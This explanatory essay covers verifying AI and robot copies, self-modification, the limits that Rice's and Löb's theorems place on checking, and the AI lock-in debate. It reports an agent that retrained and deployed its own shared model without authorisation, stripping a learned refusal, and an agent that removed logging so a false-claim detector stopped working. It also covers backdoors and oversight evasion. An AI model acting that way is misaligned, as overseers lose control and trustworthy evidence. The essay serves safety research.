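In both versions, people made every part. The machines arranged parts in the right order, which is much easier than making motors, latches and computer chips from raw material. Von Neumann's complete machine still exists only in simulation.

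### Attesting a group of robots

Attesting a large group of robots can be slow if a verifier has to query each one separately. In 2015, N. Asokan and colleagues published SEDA, the first scheme for attesting a group of networked devices together.

In SEDA, the devices form a tree. Each device checks the ones directly below it, adds their results to the totals they report for their own branches, and passes the new totals upwards. The verifier receives one combined result. If each device has two others below it, a tree of a million devices has only 20 levels, and many branches can work in parallel. SEDA was implemented on two types of small embedded system and simulated for large groups. SANA, a 2016 scheme that lets anyone verify the combined result, attested a million simulated devices in 2.5 seconds.

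A device that approved everything below it could hide the faults of a whole branch. SEDA prevents altered software from doing this by keeping the checking program and its keys in protected hardware, but it assumes that nobody tampers with that hardware. DARPA, a 2016 scheme unrelated to the American defence agency, addresses physical tampering. It assumes that an attacker must take a device out of service for some time to open it. The devices regularly exchange signals, and any device that stays silent for too long is treated as suspect.

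These schemes were designed for devices from an ordinary factory, where a trusted party installs the protected program and the keys. In a group of self-replicating robots, each parent would make its child's checking hardware. A parent with a faulty design or inaccurate tools could produce a child whose protected checker approves everything, and that child would then check others.

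## Copies that are meant to change

Owners of AI systems often want copies that differ from the original. They may compress the weights to fit a smaller machine, fine-tune the model (train it a little further) for a new job, or edit its scaffold. A checker that compares hashes rejects all of these copies along with the damaged ones.

A checker for copies that are meant to change has to establish both whether an authorized party approved the change and whether the copy still has the properties that matter, because either can be true without the other.

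| Change to the copy | Did the owner approve it? | Did the important properties survive? |
|---|---|---|
| The owner quantises the weights, and the model answers as before | yes | yes |
| The owner fine-tunes the model, which then stops refusing dangerous requests | yes | no |
| A bit flips in the last place of one weight | no | yes |
| An agent retrains the model unasked, and it stops refusing dangerous requests | no | no |

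A comparison with the original hash would reject all four copies. If the owner signed each approved version, a signature check would accept the first two. A good behavioural test would accept the first and third.

A damaged copy can also recover its abilities without recovering its original bits. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a model with 27 billion weights repaired a damaged copy of itself without reading the original weights. The repair restored the copy's accuracy on image tasks to over 80% of the original level, though someone would still have to decide whether that was good enough.

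With a looser standard, it also matters which version the checker compares each copy with. Suppose a copy passes if its test score is no more than 1% below its parent's. The score can then fall by half over 69 generations without any copy failing. Comparing every copy with the first one prevents this, but it also rules out any later change that the owner wants if the first test penalises it.

### Agents that changed their own model or checks

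*Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026 by the security research company Irregular, describes an agent that replaced its own model while doing routine maintenance. Separate instances of the same open-weight model powered the coding agent and an application that the agent maintained. The application translated plain requests into kelp, a query language that the researchers had made up, and it scored 0% on the test queries at the start.

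The researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. They did not mention training. The agent had access to the application's code, the model's weights and training tools, and it could deploy a new model. It identified the shared model as the source of the problem, fine-tuned it and deployed the new version. From then on, the new model powered both the application and future instances of the agent.

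Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to weights and training tools, and less likely when there was a clear way to fix the application itself. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, though they completed the whole replacement less reliably. The experiments used an invented language that no model had seen in training, which made retraining an unusually natural remedy. They therefore show that this can happen, but give little evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary companies.

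Irregular also showed that such retraining can have lasting side effects. The updated model could absorb sensitive information and reproduce it later without access to the source. In another demonstration, the retraining removed a refusal the model had learned. Every service and agent that used the shared model inherited these changes.

The agent in these experiments already had the access it needed to train a model and put it into service. Each can be legitimate work, but nobody had authorised the agent to do both together. Irregular therefore wants separate controls on whether an agent may modify the model and on how people evaluate and approve the result.

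An agent can also interfere with a check it cannot see. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which coding agents produce new agents by rewriting their own code, while the underlying model stays fixed. Over 80 rounds, the system kept the new agents that ran and could still edit code. The agents' score on SWE-bench, a set of real programming tasks, rose from 20% to 50%.

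In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix a common fault, in which an agent claims to have used a tool, such as a program that runs tests, when it has not. The agent's code logged markers when it used a tool, and a detector used these markers to catch false claims. One agent removed the logging, despite instructions to leave the markers alone, so the detector no longer worked. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they saw more such gaming when the code was visible.

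The detector never changed, so a hash of its code would have matched. Keeping a checker out of an agent's reach does not help much if the agent still produces the evidence that the checker uses. The researchers could find the cause because the system kept earlier versions of the agents and recorded how each one had changed.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) looked for unintended harm from changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow. The study found the risk widespread, even among agents built on the strongest models of the time. A checker that covered only the model's weights would miss changes to the memory, tools and workflow.

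### Records of approved changes

CoSAI recommends that the owner sign each new version and link the signature to earlier ones, which creates a chain of records. Suppose the owner of the five-number package changes the last number from 5 to 6. The total becomes 15, and the owner signs a statement that version 2, with a total of 15, replaces version 1, with a total of 14. A later copy containing 3, 1, 9, 1, 6 adds up to 20. No signed statement lists that total, so a sound checker rejects the copy.

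The chain doesn't help if a system can get its own changes signed. The agent in Irregular's set-up could have done this if the publishing software had signed new models automatically.

A signed record may also describe the change wrongly. A verifier would have to repeat the training to confirm that certain data turned one set of weights into another, but this takes a lot of computation and rarely produces exactly the same weights. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed a check that requires less computation. The trainer saves the weights at intervals and records the data used between saves. The verifier then reruns some of the steps and accepts small differences due to rounding. Later researchers, including some members of the same group, found that forged records could still pass.

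### Evaluators that the agent cannot edit

In Zhang and colleagues' system, agents could rewrite their own code but not the outer program that chose which agents to develop further and stored the results. Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026), in *SIA*, applied a similar division to a system that changes both scaffold and weights. A second model reads the full record of the agent's work and decides whether to rewrite the scaffold or train the weights. People supply the task and the program that grades the answers, and the agent can read the data but not alter it.

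On one task, choosing among 191 criminal charges in Chinese cases, scaffold changes raised accuracy from 13.5% to 50.0%, and training then raised it to 70.1%. According to the paper, the agent's programs ran against the test cases during training too, so the final figure may partly reflect adjustment to those cases. A fixed grader also misses changes in behavior it doesn't test. An agent could get better at classifying crimes but stop refusing harmful requests, and this score would reflect only the improvement.

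A fixed test has another weakness, which Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, a group led from Cambridge, encountered in long runs. Once all the candidates were strong, they scored about the same and the test could no longer separate them. In June 2026 the group described the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which lets the evaluator improve as well. The evaluator is an AI agent too, and the system replaces it under strict conditions:

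1. The system freezes the current evaluator. Agents edit their own code and get scores from it.
2. At a checkpoint, the system tests the evaluator and its challengers on a fixed set of real examples with known answers.
3. A challenger takes over only if a cautious estimate of its accuracy is higher. If there is a tie, the current evaluator stays.
4. After a replacement, the system deletes every score that the old evaluator gave and ranks the agents again.

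The cautious estimate makes it harder for a challenger to win by luck on a few examples. Suppose the current evaluator gets 80 of 100 examples right and a challenger gets 8 of 9. The challenger's 89% is higher, but one common formula gives a lower bound on true accuracy of 71% for the current evaluator and 56% for the challenger, so the challenger loses. The gaps between checkpoints double each time to limit how often the system has to score old agents again, which it does after every replacement.

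With a similar amount of search, a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of papers from this system's best paper-writing agent, compared with 21.8% from one developed against a fixed evaluator. One reviewer came from the group's own system. On mathematical proofs, the best agent had a higher average score than a hand-designed system but produced fewer complete proofs.

In the coding experiments, nine in ten accepted edits changed code that the coder and its reviewer shared. Iacob and colleagues consider this an advantage, since one good edit tends to improve both. It is a worry for anyone who wants the reviewer to catch the coder's faults, because a bad edit can also affect both. The fixed examples would reveal such a fault only if it changed the reviewer's answers on them.

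The experiments also showed that reviewers accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as readily as human-written ones, a bias that AI checkers may share. The group reduced the difference by rewarding new reviewers for catching the AI-written papers that their predecessors had accepted.

Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed examples keep the evaluator from drifting but also limit it to what those examples can measure. They describe their results as early and based on short runs. Wen (2026) likewise names independent validation as one of the field's central constraints in the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*.

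### Tests of shared origin and similar behaviour

If a copy arrives without a record, a verifier can still look for signs that it descends from a known model. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that compares the two models' weights. A network's internal units have no natural order, so networks trained from separate random starting points arrange them differently, but fine-tuning largely preserves the arrangement. The tester shuffles one model's units, say, 999 times. If the original arrangement matches the other model better than every shuffled one does, the chance of that happening with unrelated models is one in 1,000. The method identified every related pair among the 210 possible pairs of 21 open-weight models.

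Comparing answers is less reliable, but it works without access to the weights. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, tested whether two models give the same next word more often than unrelated models do. Across more than 600 models, the test found 80 to 90% of the descendants, and 90 to 95% of the models it labelled as descendants were descendants. In a collection with fewer true descendants, a larger share of the matches would be false.

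A copy can descend from the original and still be unsound. The retrained model in Irregular's experiments had lost refusals, but a perfect test of descent would have accepted it because it came directly from the original.

Other tests check whether two models behave alike. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares text samples from a reference model with samples from a service that claims to run it. With about ten samples per prompt, the test detected a typical alteration, such as quantisation or fine-tuning, about 77% of the time. Of 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that did not match the output of the published weights. The differences might come from harmless compression, and the test does not show whether they matter.

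*Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes how a known change can hide an unknown one. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. Their weights all differ from the originals, so a user cannot tell from the changed weights whether that person also added a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a certain trigger.

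Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by altering internal activity while the models ran. An adjustment based on a published method for detecting such behaviour worked no better than random ones. An adjustment based on the trigger worked better, but a user would not normally know the trigger. The researchers also found that multiple-choice tests can miss damage to a model's written answers, so a copy may keep its benchmark score even if its written answers have become worse.

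More tests reduce the uncertainty, but no finite set of tests can establish that two models behave identically on untried inputs unless someone also knows how the models work inside. If a copy behaves correctly on 3,000 randomly chosen prompts, a tester can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about one in 1,000 prompts of that kind. But if it fails on only one prompt in a billion, those 3,000 tests have about a three in a million chance of finding the fault.

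### What Rice's theorem rules out

A mathematical proof can cover untested inputs, but no one can fully automate such proofs. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties that depend only on what a program computes, such as "accepts the number 14". He proved that if some programs have such a property and others do not, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

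The reason goes back to Alan Turing, who showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a procedure could always determine whether a program accepts the number 14. To find out whether some program X stops, a person could write a new program that first runs X and then accepts any number. This new program accepts 14 if and only if X stops, so the procedure would also determine whether X stops. Since no procedure can always do that, this one cannot exist. A similar argument works for every property that the theorem covers, including "behaves exactly like the original on all inputs".

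Despite Rice's theorem, people can prove things about particular programs, as the developers of verified compilers have done. A checker can also reject every program it fails to prove sound, which is safe but means rejecting some good copies. The theorem does not apply to properties of the file itself, such as its hash or length, which a checker can always compute.

A neural network on its own is also much simpler than an arbitrary program. With fixed weights and a limit on the length of its input and output, it always finishes. In principle, someone could compare two such models on every possible input, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different prompts of 100 tokens, far too many to try. An agent whose scaffold lets it write and run its own programs is closer to the general case Rice considered.

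### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

A system could try to avoid bad changes by requiring a proof before each one. In *Goedel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a machine that changes itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. The machine can change even the part that searches for proofs in this way. Zhang and colleagues, whose system is named after this idea, judge that such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so they rely on tests instead.

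Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, identified a difficulty that would remain even if finding proofs were easy. It rests on a theorem that the mathematician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let *T* be a formal system, a set of axioms and rules for proofs, that includes ordinary arithmetic. Löb's theorem states:

If *T* proves "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true", then *T* proves *P*.

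A short proof uses Kurt Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose *T* proves "if *T* proves *P*, then *P*". If we add "*P* is false" to *T* as a new axiom, the enlarged system can prove that *T* does not prove *P*. This amounts to proving its own consistency, because adding "*P* is false" could cause a contradiction only if *T* proved *P*. By Gödel's result, the enlarged system is therefore inconsistent, so *T* proves *P*.

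Yudkowsky and Herreshoff apply the theorem to an agent that acts only when it has proved in *T* that the action serves its goal. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The agent considers building a successor with the same goal, which will also act only on proofs in *T*.
2. The agent cannot predict each action of the successor, which may know more or reason faster. It needs a general guarantee.
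3. It does know that the successor will take an action only if *T* proves that the action serves the goal.
4. To conclude that the action really will serve the goal, the agent has to prove in *T* that whatever *T* proves about such actions is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, *T* can prove this about an action only if *T* already proves that the action serves the goal. A guarantee covering every possible action would make *T* prove that all of them serve the goal, including harmful ones.

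If *T* is sound, the agent therefore cannot approve a successor that reasons as it does, even if the successor is trustworthy. It could approve a successor that uses a weaker system. For example, if *T*₁ is *T* plus the axiom that everything *T* proves is true, an agent using *T*₁ can trust a successor using *T*. But each generation then has a weaker system than its parent, and a line that starts with ten such axioms runs out after ten generations.

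Mathematicians face the same limit when they check their own tools. In 2006 John Harrison used the proof assistant HOL Light to verify a detailed model of its own core. He had to use the ordinary version of its logic to prove a weakened version sound, and a strengthened version to prove the ordinary one sound.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff present ways around the obstacle. One, due to Benja Fallenstein, uses a formal system containing an unspecified number, which represents the remaining levels of trust. The successor gets the same system with the number reduced by one. Because nobody ever gives the number a specific value, parent and successor can use the same rules. They conclude that such methods technically avoid the obstacle but only partly answer the underlying question of how an agent can coherently trust its own reasoning.

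Simply giving the agent more trust in its successor can cause the opposite problem. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, describe an agent that has to press a button but can do so at any time. It reasons that its successor will make sure someone presses the button, so it can safely put off the task. Every successor reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

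Another reply uses probability instead of proof. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and comes to trust its own later estimates without treating them as certain. The procedure needs far too much computation for practical use, and it covers beliefs but not the decision to build a successor.

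The obstacle also matters less if the agent does not need a general guarantee. Löb's theorem still allows it to check a particular proof about a particular action. The theorem also allows a checker to confirm that a copy's hash matches, since this does not require judging whether the original reasons correctly. An agent that accepts successors because they pass tests, as in the work by Zhang and colleagues, avoids the theorem too, but it can be wrong about any behaviour the tests did not cover.

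## Whether digital copies could keep the same goals for millions of years

A developer can test each new version of a system before replacing the old one. But over millions of years, even very rare mistakes in testing would add up unless something kept returning the system to its original goals. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could make such correction possible, and that an institution run by AI systems could pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

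They call a feature of the future locked in once an event has ruled out most of the ways it might have turned out. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky had called lock-in one of the weakest parts of his case that this century could shape the very distant future, partly because no in-depth technical report supported it.

Finnveden and colleagues assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They argue that lock-in would be feasible, not that it is likely or desirable. Their case has five main premises:

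1. Digital minds can store detailed goals. Nobody can ask the writers of the Bible about modern technology, but a stored AI, or a detailed simulation of a human brain, could judge new cases.
2. Error correction can keep the stored record exact.
3. Copies in distant places can protect it from local disasters.
4. AI systems can keep interpreting the goal and acting on it while they learn about a changing world.
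5. An institution with overwhelming military and economic power can prevent anyone from overthrowing it.

They consider the fourth premise less certain than the others. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but cannot rule out every way goals might drift. They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, because an institution could last that long without any progress. Their exceptions are a meeting with a powerful alien civilisation, the eventual end of usable resources, and a physical event that disrupts the whole universe.

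### Five copies of every bit

A reader asked how much extra storage it would take to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) intact for a billion years with less than a 1% chance of error. Finnveden answered with a rough calculation. He assumed that each bit has about a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on any day. That figure is for computer memory, which he expects to be less reliable than long-term storage. In his calculation, the computer stores several copies of each bit and resets them all to the majority value once a day.

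| Copies of each bit | Chance of losing a given bit in a billion years | Expected losses in a petabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | nearly every bit |
| 3 | about 1 in 4 billion | about 2 million bits |
| 5 | about 1 in 80 billion billion | about 0.0001 bits |

Finnveden then allowed for accidents that destroy a whole machine. If each of five sites has a 0.1% chance of failing on any day, and someone replaces a failed copy within a day, the chance that the five never all fail at once in a billion years is about 99.96%. Storing five copies of each bit at each of five sites takes 25 petabytes.

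The calculation treats errors in the voting itself as negligible, but whether they are depends on how the voting works. A petabyte has 8 million billion bits, so voting on each bit daily for a billion years takes about 3 × 10²⁷ votes. If one voter reset all five copies of a bit, a single mistake would change the record permanently, and the voter would have to make fewer than one mistake in about 3 × 10²⁹ votes. If each copy has its own voter, as in von Neumann's bundles of wires, a mistake affects only one copy, and the next day's vote can correct it. Finnveden notes that the design has to avoid errors shared across copies and might need somewhat more than five copies.

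The 99.96% figure also holds only if the sites fail independently. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or permanent collapse. If a shared risk of that size could destroy all five sites at once, the record would have only a 37% chance of surviving a million years, and practically no chance of surviving a billion. They reply that machines would be much hardier than people. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by blocking sunlight, and machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust settled. This is a good answer for natural disasters, but it doesn't cover a faulty software update sent to every site, which would be a more likely shared cause of failure in a system built from identical copies.

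The reader who had asked about the petabyte also wondered whether an institution that used 24/25 of its storage for spare copies would lose out to less careful rivals. Finnveden answered that this depends on how much of its data needs protection. Protecting every bit would probably be a serious handicap, but protecting only a few crucial files, such as the minds of its decision-makers, would take little storage. He also suspects that random errors would more often split an institution into quarrelling factions than slowly change its values, so even an institution that did not mind its values drifting would want to prevent such errors.

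### A preserved file and the systems that use it

Error correction ensures that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly. Finnveden and colleagues point out that it does not prevent changes that a program makes when it runs correctly. An agent that keeps notes may behave differently next year even if its weights stay the same, and one that trains on new experience changes its weights by design.

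The hardware will also change, since no chip lasts a million years. New chips may round numbers differently, which can alter a model's answers. In principle, software can imitate an old chip exactly, so the institution could run the original program on any later machine. But it would have to confirm that the imitation was exact, and factories would have to keep making working machines. Kowald argued that manufacturing of space probes can get worse even if the instructions never change.

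To limit drift from learning, Finnveden and colleagues propose that, for important decisions, the institution start fresh copies of the stored original mind, tell them what they need to know about the present, and ask for their judgement. Each judge starts from the same original, so drift cannot build up from one judge to the next, just as errors cannot build up when a checker compares every copy with the first one.

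A mind stored a million years ago would know nothing about the world it had to judge, while the systems briefing it would have been learning all that time. A slanted briefing could mislead it even if it had been perfectly preserved. Finnveden and colleagues suggest giving several fresh copies different summaries, with the arguments in different orders, and letting them advise on how to brief further copies. If the verdict depends on the order of the arguments, the process has gone wrong.

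For everyday work, the institution would often reset systems to a state it had tested thoroughly. Systems whose jobs need long experience couldn't be reset as often, so less experienced copies would supervise them. For example, a researcher might spend years on a problem, but copies that had spent much less time on it would have to approve each new design. The institution would also retest systems in simulated emergencies and examine their internal computations. New designs would need such tests too, because Löb's theorem is an obstacle to a general proof that a successor reasons soundly.

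Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that tests can miss a system that behaves badly only in situations the testers cannot create. For example, a system might behave badly only when given the factors of an enormous number. It can check the factors by multiplying them, but the testers may have no practical way of finding them to use in a test. The testers would have to rely on supervision whenever such an input appeared, or on tools that reveal what the system would do. It is uncertain whether anyone can build good enough tools, but Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could if it were willing to choose its AI designs partly for how easy they are to inspect.

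They also propose majority votes among systems with different experiences, to remove random drift. But voting can make systematic drift worse, and copies of one mind are likely to find the same bad arguments persuasive. If 101 systems consider an argument independently and each has a 10% chance of wrongly accepting it, the majority will practically never be wrong, but if that chance rises to 60%, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time.

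In the online discussion of *AGI and Lock-In*, a reader described a hypothetical civilisation that has locked in the goal of producing as much pleasure as possible. One of its AI systems finds an argument for a design that seems to produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument exploits a flaw that all the civilisation's AI systems share, and the design produces something other than pleasure. By adopting it, the civilisation stops pursuing its goal, even though every copy of the goal is intact.

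Finnveden broadly agreed that this was an open problem for any civilisation that keeps thinking about its values. His best guess was that a competent one would probably get the right answer eventually, at least where a well-defined right answer exists, because it could repeat its reasoning under many conditions and have many different systems review it. Alternatively, an institution could let a few of its systems develop new technology but bar them all from anything resembling philosophy, which he called a bad idea. The reader doubted that this would work, because new technology often raises philosophical questions, such as how to use it safely. The reader also argued that knowing whether a goal can be locked in means little without knowing how much value would be lost. If the only way to do it wastes 99% of what the future could have been worth, that loss matters more than whether it is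 feasible.

### Whether an AI's goals could be a separate file

Much of this machinery would be unnecessary if an AI system stored its goals separately from what it learned. Another reader suggested that lock-in would then happen by default, without any special institution. Finnveden agreed that keeping enough spare copies of the file of values would make most of the discussion of drift irrelevant. He had mostly been imagining the harder case, in which goals are spread through the system, as human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions.

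Current language models look more like the harder case. Their weights contain no separate file of values, and in Irregular's experiments, retraining a model for one purpose removed a refusal it had learned earlier. This evidence applies to present training methods, and future designs could differ.

Even a separate file might not be enough. Finnveden and colleagues note that most goals depend on other concepts the system has learned. A file could preserve the instruction "protect democracy" without error for a million years, but if the system's concept of democracy changed in that time, the same words would lead it to act differently.

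### Landry and Ellen's objection

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen think that no method could keep a self-maintaining AI safe for people in the long run. Ellen sets out the argument in *The Control Problem*, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. A fully self-sufficient AI would have to maintain its own hardware and make replacement parts, so it would consist of a changing population of components.
2. To stay aligned with any goal, it would have to observe its effects on the world, compare them with its internal values and correct the differences.
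3. It could observe and predict only a tiny share of those effects, and small ones can grow into large ones before it corrects them.
4. Components that happen to bring about the conditions for their own upkeep and copying would become more common, whatever the system's goals.
5. Machines and human bodies need different conditions. Electronics can operate over a much wider range of temperatures and pressures, for example.
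6. The environment would therefore gradually change to suit the machines, until people could no longer survive in it.

Ellen calls the process in the fourth step substrate-needs convergence. One of his illustrations is *Toxoplasma*, a parasite that makes infected rats attracted to the smell of cat urine. Cats then eat the rats and become the parasite's next hosts. The rat is far more capable than the parasite, but it cannot detect what is happening. Ellen adds that controls that protect people to the machines' disadvantage would make the machines less successful at reproducing, so selection would remove them. Selection can likewise remove a checker that slows copying without preventing any failed copies.

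Ellen argues against relying on error correction because each level of a system has its own kinds of error. Spare copies can repair a flipped bit, but they don't help decide whether something a neural network has learned is an error. Inspection also takes time, during which an error's effects spread, and the inspecting software needs inspection too.

Finnveden and colleagues already accept part of this. They say that error correction does not cover changes from learning, and they rely on resets, supervision and tests to handle those changes. An objection to error-correcting codes alone therefore does not refute them. Landry and Ellen's argument is broader because it applies to every method that works by detecting and correcting errors.

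One reader replied that an aligned AI in sole control of the world would see this danger and choose to prevent it. Before acting, it could design a successor with such strong error correction that practically no copy would be corrupted before the end of the universe. Ellen answered that this assumes the control he believes is impossible and attributes "a magical quality" to error correction. He is right that error-correcting codes alone could not guarantee this. But the reader's argument also relies on the AI's ability to plan ahead, and Ellen has not shown that planning must fail.

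The third step is the most convincing, because no controller can track everything it affects. But a controller may not need to track everything to do its job. A thermostat keeps a room warm without following each molecule of air, and Toom's rule removes islands of errors even though no cell detects a whole island. To reach their conclusion, Landry and Ellen need to show that the effects a system cannot track will keep pushing it in the same direction, faster than it can correct the results it notices.

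Whether copies keep the same goals depends partly on whether inspections remove variants faster than the variants spread. Suppose a variant component leaves 1% more copies per generation than the normal one. If inspections remove 2% of variants per generation, the variants' share shrinks by about 1% each time. If inspections remove only 0.5%, variants become about 140 times as common after 1,000 generations, as long as they are still rare. Selection would also favour variants that inspectors tend to miss. Finnveden and colleagues expect little variation for selection to act on, because error correction would nearly eliminate copying errors and frequent resets would remove many other differences. That is more plausible for software than for factories and mines. Nobody has measured the copying advantage or the removal rate for a self-maintaining AI, because none exists. *The Control Problem*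 omits the formal reasoning behind its claim.

### Copying a mistake exactly

Some people accept that digital copying could be almost perfect and see this as a danger. Living things copy themselves inaccurately and keep changing, so a harmful lineage may split, weaken or lose out to others. If an AI system with bad goals took over and then copied itself without errors, its copies would keep those goals for as long as they existed. Finnveden and colleagues likewise warn that stable institutions with badly chosen, inflexible values could be an existential risk (a threat to humanity's whole future).

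Allowing more copying errors would be a poor way to correct a flawed goal, because random changes don't tend to improve goals and selection favours whatever copies itself best. Finnveden and colleagues suggest making an institution resist all changes except those it has agreed to allow, such as the results of votes or moral reflection. People could then correct the original goal, as long as the system kept respecting their decisions.

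Later proposals for interrupting a harmful lock-in include adding random noise to an AI's weights as it runs, restricting what it can do, building in an expiry date, and restarting it regularly. These proposals remain theoretical and apply to AI of roughly human ability that cannot redesign itself. Noise strong enough to disturb the goal would probably also make the system worse at useful work. Restarting could instead prolong the lock-in, since Finnveden and colleagues propose resets as a way to prevent drift. A restarted system may lose its current control over events, but the restart also restores its original goal unless someone changes the stored version first.

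Finnveden agrees that, in practice, competition between several powers might also prevent lock-in. But he sees a real chance that they would agree on a permanent compromise, or that each would become stable because defence was much easier than attack.

### Facts about copying and the meaning of "the same goal"

Evidence could settle some of these disagreements, including much of Landry and Ellen's dispute with their critics. Engineers can measure how often bits fail and whether distant sites fail together. Experiments can test whether training on one task changes a model's behaviour on others, and how quickly inspectors find altered components. But an experiment on a complete self-maintaining AI would be dangerous if Landry and Ellen are right.

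Other disagreements would remain even if copying were perfect. Suppose an institution's founders tell it to make every major decision democratically, and after a thousand years it has to decide whether AI systems should vote. Two fresh copies of the original judge hear the same arguments in different orders and reach opposite conclusions. Both started out bit-identical to the stored mind, so no integrity check can show which has kept the founders' goal.

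Finnveden and colleagues would treat such a split as a sign of drift or ambiguity. They would also suspect drift if the original mind heard a fair summary of a later version's views and was confident that the later version had broken a rule the original never wanted broken. This second test gives the less informed mind the final say, so it could also block a change that corrected one of the founders' mistakes. That would suit someone who values the founders' exact judgements, but perhaps not someone who values what they were trying to achieve.

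Finnveden and colleagues also accept that careful moral reasoning might lead institutions with very different starting goals to similar conclusions. In that case, only institutions that refused to pursue some philosophical questions could lock in widely different goals. They hope few institutions would refuse.
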